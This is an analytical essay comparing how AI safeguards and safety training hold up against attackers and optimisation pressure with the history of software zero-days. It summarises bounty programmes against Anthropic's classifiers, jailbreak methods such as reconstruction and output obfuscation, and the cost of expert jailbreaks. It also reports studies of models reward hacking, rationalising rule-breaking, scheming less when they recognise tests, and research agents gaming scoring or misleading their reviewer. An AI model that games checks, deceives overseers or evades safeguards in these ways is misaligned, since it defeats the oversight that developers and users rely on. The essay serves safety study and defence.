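Several well-known universal jailbreaks still worked on models without classifiers, but none appeared among the successful reports. The best reports mostly reworded a question into a milder one or drew out very long answers. Both methods could earn points from the grader without getting much dangerous detail. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target the weakest component, which here was the scoring rather than the safeguard.

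One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming mistake that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A review of the classifier alone would have missed this mistake, just as a review of Chrome's own code would have missed the flaw in Qualcomm's graphics library.

In a later summary, Anthropic says that a bounty programme on the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. This was probably a later contest, since Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreaks from theirs except the one that depended on the mistake.

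The counts could understate what determined attackers can do. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work, and accepted an answer as soon as it reached half the detail, so testers had little reason to go further. The top bounty of $15,000 was far below the $250,000 that Google offers for an escape from Chrome's sandbox. But the testers knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, learned which of their answers had passed before a second attempt. A misuser gets no such feedback and, without scientific training, may not recognise a good answer.

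### Reading the question and answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe further tests of the first design and three replacements. Two types of attack had got past the separate classifiers: reconstruction attacks, which hide a request by scattering it in pieces, and output obfuscation, which disguises the answer. Each classifier saw only half of the exchange, and the input classifier did not check a message again once the chatbot had begun to reply.

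Their first change was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the message that prompted it. This took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they next added a first stage that needs less compute, which screens all traffic and sends on only the suspicious part, about 10%. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses the chatbot's activations, the large sets of internal numbers it produces as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for harm. Because the chatbot has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

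When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also examines the exchange. The final score combines the two almost equally:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The two parts work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

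| System | Testers' queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Both compute use and the jailbreak rate fell, but the evidence for lower compute use is much stronger. If the final system were no more robust than the two-stage one, a gap in jailbreak rates at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about half the time. For the final system and the original classifiers, the equivalent figure is about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the original, a gap that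 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat every query as independent, when one tester can send thousands. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty partway through. Reading both halves of the exchange probably made jailbreaks rarer, but it's unclear from these tests whether the last step reduced them further.

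Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the original classifiers were universal, meaning they drew answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail. Testers found one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier and none of the final system. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. People with more time or better tools than the paid testers might therefore have beaten the final system too.

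Attackers who get through may also get a less capable chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that still got past the safeguards. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who accepts this loss settles for less than full control, as the one behind the malicious Samsung photos did. The researchers worried about the difference between the two results because it suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy even less.

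### Expert time as a price

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent of an exploit's price is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. But two models are too few to show a trend, and AISI also found wide differences between models released at about the same time. By then it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

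In 2026 AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an AISI researcher said that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

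| Source of the figure | Model and subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier model, biology | 10 minutes |
| AISI | Model released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | One model, biology | About 5 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | Same model, other subjects | About 10 minutes |
| The Decoder | GPT-5.5, cyber attacks | 6 hours |
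| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude, separate classifiers, weapons | 27 hours on average |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude, exchange classifier, weapons | 100 hours |

AISI's experts produced the shorter times and bounty hunters self-reported the longer ones, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It does show a large difference between subjects that developers defend heavily and those they don't.

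These times leave out failed searches. The one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's final system took its finder 30 hours, but the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. Anyone commissioning such a jailbreak would also have to pay for much of the unsuccessful work, which is one reason exploit chains cost so much.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much it costs to break the safeguards of four models. FAR.AI tested them on chemical, biological and cyber attacks under identical conditions. Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost under $300, as did breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a minimum, but it is far less than the millions of dollars that Apple says an iPhone spyware chain costs.

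Claude Fable 5 also shows that a model that is hard to jailbreak in one test may still be vulnerable. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using it, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the reason was a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic addressed before restoring the model on July 1. FAR.AI published its results four weeks later, so they may describe the repaired safeguards.

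Automation could make jailbreaks easier to find again, as AI seems to have done for bugs in Apple devices. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The system cards of late 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its risks and how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) divides its jailbreak tests into static and multi-turn ones. A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, so a good score shows that recorded attacks no longer work, but not how the model would respond to one that nobody has recorded. A multi-turn test spreads the attack over a conversation.

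OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. OpenAI rates both models at its Critical level of cybersecurity capability, which made safeguards more important when that resistance fell.

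An outside test found a related weakness in refusal training. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of requests for help with evading screening. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused these requests, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same situation. SecureBio reported this on October 30 and by November 6 had an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the other layers made up for the failure in refusal training. This was a single benchmark, not a sustained attempt to find a jailbreak.

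Windows carries most of its mitigations from one release to the next, but refusal training may need repair with each new model. Making models more capable doesn't remove that need. Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relation between scores on hard science questions and resistance to attack, with differences in ability accounting for about 10% of the differences in resistance.

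### How new the surviving attacks were

Cunningham and colleagues call the weaknesses they found in Anthropic's first classifiers novel, but the types of attack were already known. The 2025 testers had tried splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and encoding the text, and Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that this coverage was incomplete, much as Chrome's developers had known about one special Windows handle and missed another.

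On the scale used for software, these attacks use a familiar method against a new component, the gap between two classifiers that each saw half of the exchange. Some variants may count as new techniques, but they would form a new class only in a catalogue that lists every kind of disguise separately.

Other common types are older still. Kumari's November 2026 article *Explained* lists role-play, coded language and gradual escalation over several messages, which Microsoft described in 2024. AISI called the seven-hour jailbreak novel but hasn't said what was new about it. Withholding such details makes sense for safety, but outsiders then can't tell whether an attack belongs to a new class or is a new wording of an old one.

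AISI's automated technique of 2026 is the best candidate for a new technique. Researchers developed it, as they did most of the methods that Windows attackers later used. The published tests are also poorly suited to finding a new class of failure, because testers earned bounties only for answers to a fixed list of questions and would have earned nothing for discovering that the model could cause a quite different kind of harm.

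### Softer targets

A misuser who can't get past one model's safeguards has easier options. The same model may be much less protected on other subjects, as the figures of five hours and ten minutes suggest, though that helps a fraudster more than someone who needs biological advice. Another company's model may have weaker safeguards on the same subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the minimum standard FAR.AI set at launch consisted entirely of defences that other developers already use. The weaker companies could therefore copy the stronger ones. AISI likewise attributes the differences mainly to the effort each company puts into its defences.

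Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even less protected against misuse. AISI says that basic techniques cheaply remove their refusals, that users can switch off any separate classifier, and that the developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies people have already downloaded. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If a misuser can wait for an open model to catch up, the safeguards on the best closed model delay misuse by roughly the current gap. AISI values this delay because it gives defenders time to prepare.

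Developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that models have less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and in October 2026 called it effective and selective, but warned that the protection may not last if users train the model further.

A misuser with enough resources can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, to make a copy that may have the original's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences against people who do this without permission. OpenAI is most concerned about the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2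 Astra.

The industry has begun to consider attackers' alternatives when it rates jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, including models with fewer safeguards. Under this rule, the release of a better open-weight model could lower the rating of an existing jailbreak.

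This evidence shows that blocked misusers have alternatives, but not that they use them. Showing displacement would require following the same misusers from one model to another, as Proofpoint followed criminal groups from one file type to the next, and none of these measurements does that. A company that bans an account usually can't see where the person goes next. Bounty programmes can't show displacement either, because they pay testers to break a particular model, and a tester who switched to another would earn nothing.

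## Training misbehaviour out of AI models

Something like displacement can also happen without anyone misusing the model, when developers train it to stop doing one thing and it starts doing another. Here the pressure comes from optimisation, which means adjusting a system to score as highly as possible. If the score rewards a bad result, ruling out one way to reach it leaves the other ways open.

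### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a rule forbids the option that scores best, a strong optimiser picks the most similar option that the rule still allows.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site, illustrates the problem using a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with household chores. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine, then a new drug not on any list, and later to pay humans to hand out the heroin. Each fix seems to work until the AI can think of more options. Eventually it is too capable for anyone to edit, and it plans to alter human brains so that they make their own opiates.

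The argument assumes that the AI judges actions by their results, so whatever made the forbidden option attractive makes similar options attractive too. It also assumes a world too complicated for anyone to list all those options. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every possible drug. Finally, it assumes that the developers can't state exactly what they want. Chess programmers can, because the rules define checkmate, so they don't have to forbid bad positions one at a time.

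To illustrate when a patch works, suppose a company has an AI assistant handle complaints and scores it on how many it closes each day.

| Option | Complaints closed (the score) | Complaints solved |
|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 100 | 0 |
| Send a stock apology, then close them | 95 | 5 |
| Mark them as duplicates and close them | 90 | 0 |
| Solve the problem, then close them | 60 | 60 |

The assistant closes complaints unread. If the company forbids that, the assistant sends stock apologies, which hardly help customers. If the company also forbids stock apologies and falsely marking complaints as duplicates, the best remaining option is to solve the problem. The patches then work because they cover every bad option that scores higher than solving the problem. The penalties also have to be large enough. A 4-point penalty for closing complaints unread changes nothing, and a 20-point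 penalty only moves the assistant to stock apologies.

The patches stop working when the assistant learns a new trick, such as talking customers into withdrawing their complaints. If this closes 85 complaints a day, it scores higher than solving them. The company could instead count only complaints that customers confirm as solved, which would deal with all the bad options at once, including the new one. But the assistant might then find it easier to pester customers for confirmations than to help them.

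How much a patch helps also depends on how hard the optimiser searches. Suppose a fraction s of all possible options are bad but allowed by the rules, and score better than honest work. An optimiser that tries n options at random finds at least one of these bad options with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1%, an optimiser that tries 10 options finds one about 10% of the time, and an optimiser that tries 500 almost always does. Patches that remove nine tenths of the bad options cut those chances to about 1% and 39%. A patch that looks adequate on a weak model may therefore fail on a stronger one.

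Arbital concludes that an AI should choose only from approved strategies, rather than from any that aren't forbidden. Code signing on the iPhone follows the same principle, although attackers have got round it by making approved code do things its developers never intended.

In the discussion below the entry, a reader called Paul accepts most of this reasoning but doubts that it matters much in practice. He thinks a system that maximises a goal minus a list of bad solutions is so obviously unworkable that reasonable people will build something else. The reply is that other designs may also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options.

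Developers now train language models mostly on examples and rewards, which change what a model tends to do. How many patches a model needs therefore depends largely on how far it generalises from its training. A model that learns only "don't close complaints unread" will keep needing patches, but one that learns "don't pretend to have helped" might need very few. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) points out that nobody can list every real requirement, so a model has to apply what it learned beyond the rules it was trained on.

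### Moved, untested or hidden

When developers train out a failure and later find misbehaviour in another situation, the misbehaviour may have existed there before the training, without anyone having tested for it. The original failure may also have survived the training, with the tests no longer detecting it. Finding the misbehaviour later therefore doesn't establish that the training pushed it into the new situation.

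| Explanation | What happened | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| The failure moved | Training made it more common in another situation | A higher rate there than before the training |
| It was always there | Training didn't fully reach that situation, and nobody had tested it | A rate there no higher than before |
| It became harder to see | The model still misbehaves, but tests or monitors catch less of it | More misbehaviour once the model can't recognise the test, or once someone checks another way |

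AI developers can keep a copy of a model from before the training and run the same tests on both versions, a comparison that researchers who study software attacks cannot make.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, in direct conflict with the constitution.

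After 60 steps of this training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps the rates were about the same. Rewarding the models for following their constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the rise in harmful answers about as much, so the rule did not cause the slowdown.

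The models still seemed to remember their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers. This looks like a search for the nearest permitted reading of a rule. However, training directly rewarded the forbidden behaviour, so the experiment shows that a strong reward can override a rule. It does not show that a model moves to a neighbouring kind of misbehaviour when a rule blocks its first choice.

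The second experiment in the study involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. After training on programming tasks that rewarded this kind of cheating, the models with a constitution still learned to cheat on similar tasks. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the original model.

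On one of the two sets of programming tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats. Khursheed and colleagues think these models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also teach the model to hide its intentions.

AI agents doing safety research provide a clearer example of getting round a rule. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise ways to train failures out of other models, and forbade them to use any data from the tests that scored their work. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In ten of these, the agents created new training data that copied the format of the tests and tried to get it past the monitor, which was about as close as they could come to the forbidden data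 without using it. In 26, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight they misled the reviewer who approved proposals (some methods involved more than one of these). One lucky resubmission reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the copied formats or misleading proposals did.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe in tasks

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may also praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported the same effect in models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training process.

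The researchers then gave these models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary conversation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this reduced misbehaviour to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained, so a company that tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem.

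The highest share remaining was 70%, so misbehaviour had fallen on the agentic tests too, just by less. The safety training worked best in situations like those it used, and the remaining misbehaviour was part of the original problem, so these figures don't show that the failure moved.

Dubiński and colleagues found that other fixes for emergent misalignment left a similar gap. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when they reworded a question about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers to that question were misaligned.

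They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked for the answers as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

Earlier work had found that models trained on insecure code alone misbehaved more often when a prompt resembled programming. The ordinary conversations made this existing tendency harder to find, because they removed the misbehaviour that simple questions used to reveal. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess that fish or Python would matter.

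Adding the helpful conversations after the insecure code was more effective. With 10,000 of them, the rate of misaligned answers to questions in the Python format fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions.

Removing the bad examples doesn't always help either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on examples of agents at work, generated by a model that had been told to act harmfully. The researchers removed the harmful actions from the data, but the misalignment remained. They suspect the tendency was spread throughout the rest of the data.

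### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests differed from the training situations, so the improvement extended beyond the cases used in training.

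The models also became more aware that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that this awareness was a cause of the lower rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes one of the experiments behind this finding in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When the researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning in which it recognised the test, its covert behaviour increased.

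Test awareness probably does not explain the whole improvement. Suppose that o3 never misbehaved when it recognised a test, and that the training changed only how often it recognised one. The share of tests it failed to recognise would then have had to fall by about 97% for its measured rate of misbehaviour to fall from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model would have to recognise nearly every test, which is unlikely. But the 0.4% may be well below the rate in ordinary use.

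Safety training is not the only source of test awareness. As Hobbhahn understood it, test awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from the training stage meant to make the model behave well, while in another model it seemed to come from training for ability. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Measured misbehaviour could therefore fall from one generation of models to the next because the newer models are better at spotting tests, even if the developers had changed nothing about safety.

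Reading a model's reasoning only partly solves this problem. In one example from OpenAI, a model reasoned about maximising its reward and referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it was unclear whether it had recognised a test or was just trying to earn a high grade.

### Fixes that spread

Narrow training can spread good behaviour as well as bad. The clearest evidence of this diffusion of benefits comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers leave bad examples in the training data but add an instruction to behave badly. If the data contains programs that cheat on a test, for example, the instruction tells the model to write a program that works only on that test. The model can then learn to cheat only on request, and developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

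Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and cheating on programming tasks. The models learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. Some models trained only on cheating solutions wrote correct programs more often than before training.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This one general instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from reward hacking and from a dataset of odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned each narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but it spread much less to the rest of their behaviour. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so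 training changes the model as a whole less.

Anthropic's November 2025 study found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude. The study is better evidence than the small experiments because inoculation worked in conditions close to real training and reduced misbehaviour that the instruction had not described.

Inoculation has weaknesses, however. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective. Dubiński and colleagues found probably the clearest case in these experiments of a failure moving to different prompts instead of disappearing. Their dataset used harmless-looking personal details to teach a model to identify as Hitler when a question had a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of its answers. After inoculation with an instruction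 to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, most of the models rarely or never did so when they had no special instructions. But when they were given the inoculation instruction again, nearly all the answers came from the Hitler persona. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back in many cases.

Inoculation training had turned instructions of this kind into triggers, since models trained without inoculation showed no consistent reaction to them. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very similar to it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues found fewer triggered failures when models trained on answers they wrote themselves, or on data that included reasoning. Anthropic's training had both features, which may explain why inoculation worked well there.

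The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study provide broader evidence that fixes can spread. The study, published in August 2026, covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and measured the result on three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

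share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third would get 33% with an ordinary average but zero with this one. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one version of a failure and leaving another unchanged.

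The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the results did not generalise. This fits both sides of the argument about patches, because a single test leaves many similar failures open, while several different tests of the same failure can push a model towards the general lesson.

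Training that reduces one failure can still make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers when someone rewords a question or samples several replies. The study used 108 models, each deliberately given one kind of failure. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable habits and strengthens stable ones. Because each model started with only one failure, the results don't show one failure turning into another, but they do show that a fix for one problem can be harmful if a model also has a different one.

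Chen and colleagues took this into account when they tested their approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Agents running on a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse or made the model more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agents had produced a model that scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Because the agents targeted all ten failures, the improvement across them is not diffusion in the strict sense, and the audit did not measure any others. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

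## How often failures belong to a class nobody has catalogued

The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study could only fix failures that somebody had already built a test for. That limit is more serious if many failures are of a kind nobody has described. Nobody can count those directly, but researchers have compared many software attacks with earlier ones, and a statistical method can estimate how likely the next case is to belong to an unseen class.

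### Novel zero-days in 2021

In Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) compared the year's 58 known zero-days with earlier attacks and published research. She judged two of them (3%) novel.

The other 56 followed familiar patterns. Thirty-nine of the 58 corrupted memory, and 31 of those belonged to four classes, led by use-after-free with 17. Some attacks nearly repeated earlier ones. In 2019 attackers exploited a flaw in Chrome's audio code that let two parts of the program use the same buffer at once, and in 2021 they exploited the same mistake in another audio function. Two flaws in the Linux kernel were public before attackers used them against Android phones. Developers had discussed one in 2016 and written a patch, but nobody submitted it, and the flaw wasn't fixed until July 2021.

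Windows attackers changed targets between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, 75% of Windows zero-days were in Win32k, a component that manages windows on the screen. By 2021 its share was 20%, and that year's ten Windows zero-days affected seven different components. Stone attributes the change to Microsoft's work on locking down Win32k in Windows 10, since most of the 2019 exploits had targeted older versions that were going out of use. Hardening seems to have displaced the attackers, but only to other parts of the same system.

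Both novel zero-days came from FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. One was novel for its exploit, which built a small computer out of image commands, and the other for its escape from the sandbox. Both were new techniques rather than new classes, so the 58 zero-days included no new class. The true rate could still be above zero. If one zero-day in twenty belonged to a new class, a sample of 58 would contain none about 5% of the time.

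Both novel zero-days were on the iPhone, one of the most hardened platforms. The iPhone accounted for five of the 58 zero-days. But the two novel ones belonged to a single attack by one company, so they amount to one event. A zero-day picked at random from the 58 would be on the iPhone about 9% of the time, so one novel iPhone attack is weak evidence of a pattern. Chrome was also well defended, and none of its 14 zero-days was novel.

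Stone regards FORCEDENTRY as an example of what success would look like for defenders, because the attackers had to spend a lot of time and skill on a new way to exploit an old kind of bug. By that standard, the low rate of novelty in 2021 shows that most defences had not yet forced attackers to invent anything. The 3% rate therefore reflects the defences of 2021 and could rise as defences improve.

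The 3% could also be too low for 2021 itself. Only five of the 58 zero-days had a publicly available exploit sample. For most of the others, researchers could compare the flaw with earlier flaws but couldn't see how the attackers had exploited it, so new techniques may have gone unnoticed. Google later raised its count for 2021 from 58 to 69. The rate would be 19% if all 11 additions were novel and 3% if none were.

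Detection bias is another reason for doubt. Stone asks whether defenders keep finding the same bug patterns because those are the ones they know how to detect. She notes that from mid-2014 to 2021 researchers recorded only two zero-days in messaging apps, although attackers are known to want them, and none in cloud services, processors or phones' Wi-Fi chips.

### Variants of old bugs

Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the whole year, Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* gives 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%. Beer (2022) says the mid-year figure fits what Project Zero knows of attackers, who "take the path of least resistance".

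Even a complete fix may not last. In another post that June, Stone (2022) traced a zero-day to a flaw that developers had fully fixed in 2013. They reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code. It remained for five years, until they fixed it again in January 2022 because attackers were exploiting it.

The 24 zero-days of 2022 that weren't variants of previously reported bugs could still have been ordinary overflows or permission errors, so we can't tell from the variant count how many attacks were of a new kind. The 41% share of variants is therefore a minimum for the share of familiar attacks.

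Zero-days in browsers fell 42%, from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Security Affairs reports that Google credited browser defences and a shift by attackers to other targets. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) puts all zero-days at 69 in 2021 and 41 in 2022, so those outside browsers fell 40%, from 43 to 26. If many attackers had moved from browsers to other products, the count for other products should have fallen less, so these totals give little support to the idea of a shift.

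Of the 90 zero-days Google counted for 2025, the Chrome escape on Windows and the Android notification exploit are the best candidates for novelty. If only those two were novel, the rate would be about 2%, close to the 2021 rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the method now called Good–Turing estimation while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing after noticing that ecologists face the same problem when they catch a sample of the insects in a forest and want to know how much of its insect life belongs to species they haven't caught.

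The estimate is a simple fraction:

chance that the next case belongs to an unseen class ≈ (number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of cases).

Suppose a developer has recorded 40 incidents, and three classes of incident have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident belongs to a class not yet recorded is then about 3/40, or 7.5%.

One way to see why this works is to treat each of the 40 incidents in turn as if it hadn't happened yet. An incident would have looked familiar if another on the list belongs to the same class, and new if it is the only one of its class. Three of the 40 would have looked new, one for each class that appears only once.

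An estimate from 40 cases is imprecise. Böhme cites a proof that the average squared error is less than one divided by the number of cases, so for 40 cases the typical error could be as large as 16 percentage points, about twice the estimate.

A related formula gives a rough estimate of how many classes are missing. It divides the square of the number of classes seen once by twice the number seen twice. With three classes seen once and two seen twice, the result is 9/4, or about two missing classes, which together would account for about 7.5% of future incidents.

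The estimate depends on how broad the classes are. It would probably be zero with only two broad classes, and it would be 100% with a separate class for every incident.

The published data on zero-days are not detailed enough for a useful estimate. Stone's four largest memory classes contain 31 of the 58 zero-days, and each of the four occurred more than once. Her list doesn't sort the other 27 by class. The estimate would be zero if all 27 belonged to classes with at least two members, and 47% if each had a class of its own.

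The estimate also covers only what the collection method can catch. Böhme gives the example of a net that misses any species smaller than its mesh. A list of detected attacks has the same limit, so a low estimate means that few new classes remain among the attacks defenders can notice.

### Attackers who learn

Good–Turing estimation assumes that each class keeps roughly the same chance of turning up while the sample grows. Attackers violate this assumption because they change methods in response to what works and what defenders block.

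Böhme studied a mild version of this problem in fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find failures. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the path it takes through the code corresponds to a species. When an input reaches a new path, many fuzzers keep it and try small changes to it, which makes nearby paths more likely to turn up than before.

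In one experiment, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image library for a week. After almost six hours, the number of paths it had found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, and the estimate of how much it had covered dropped steeply and took about 12 hours to recover. Someone who had stopped just before the surge would have thought little was left to find.

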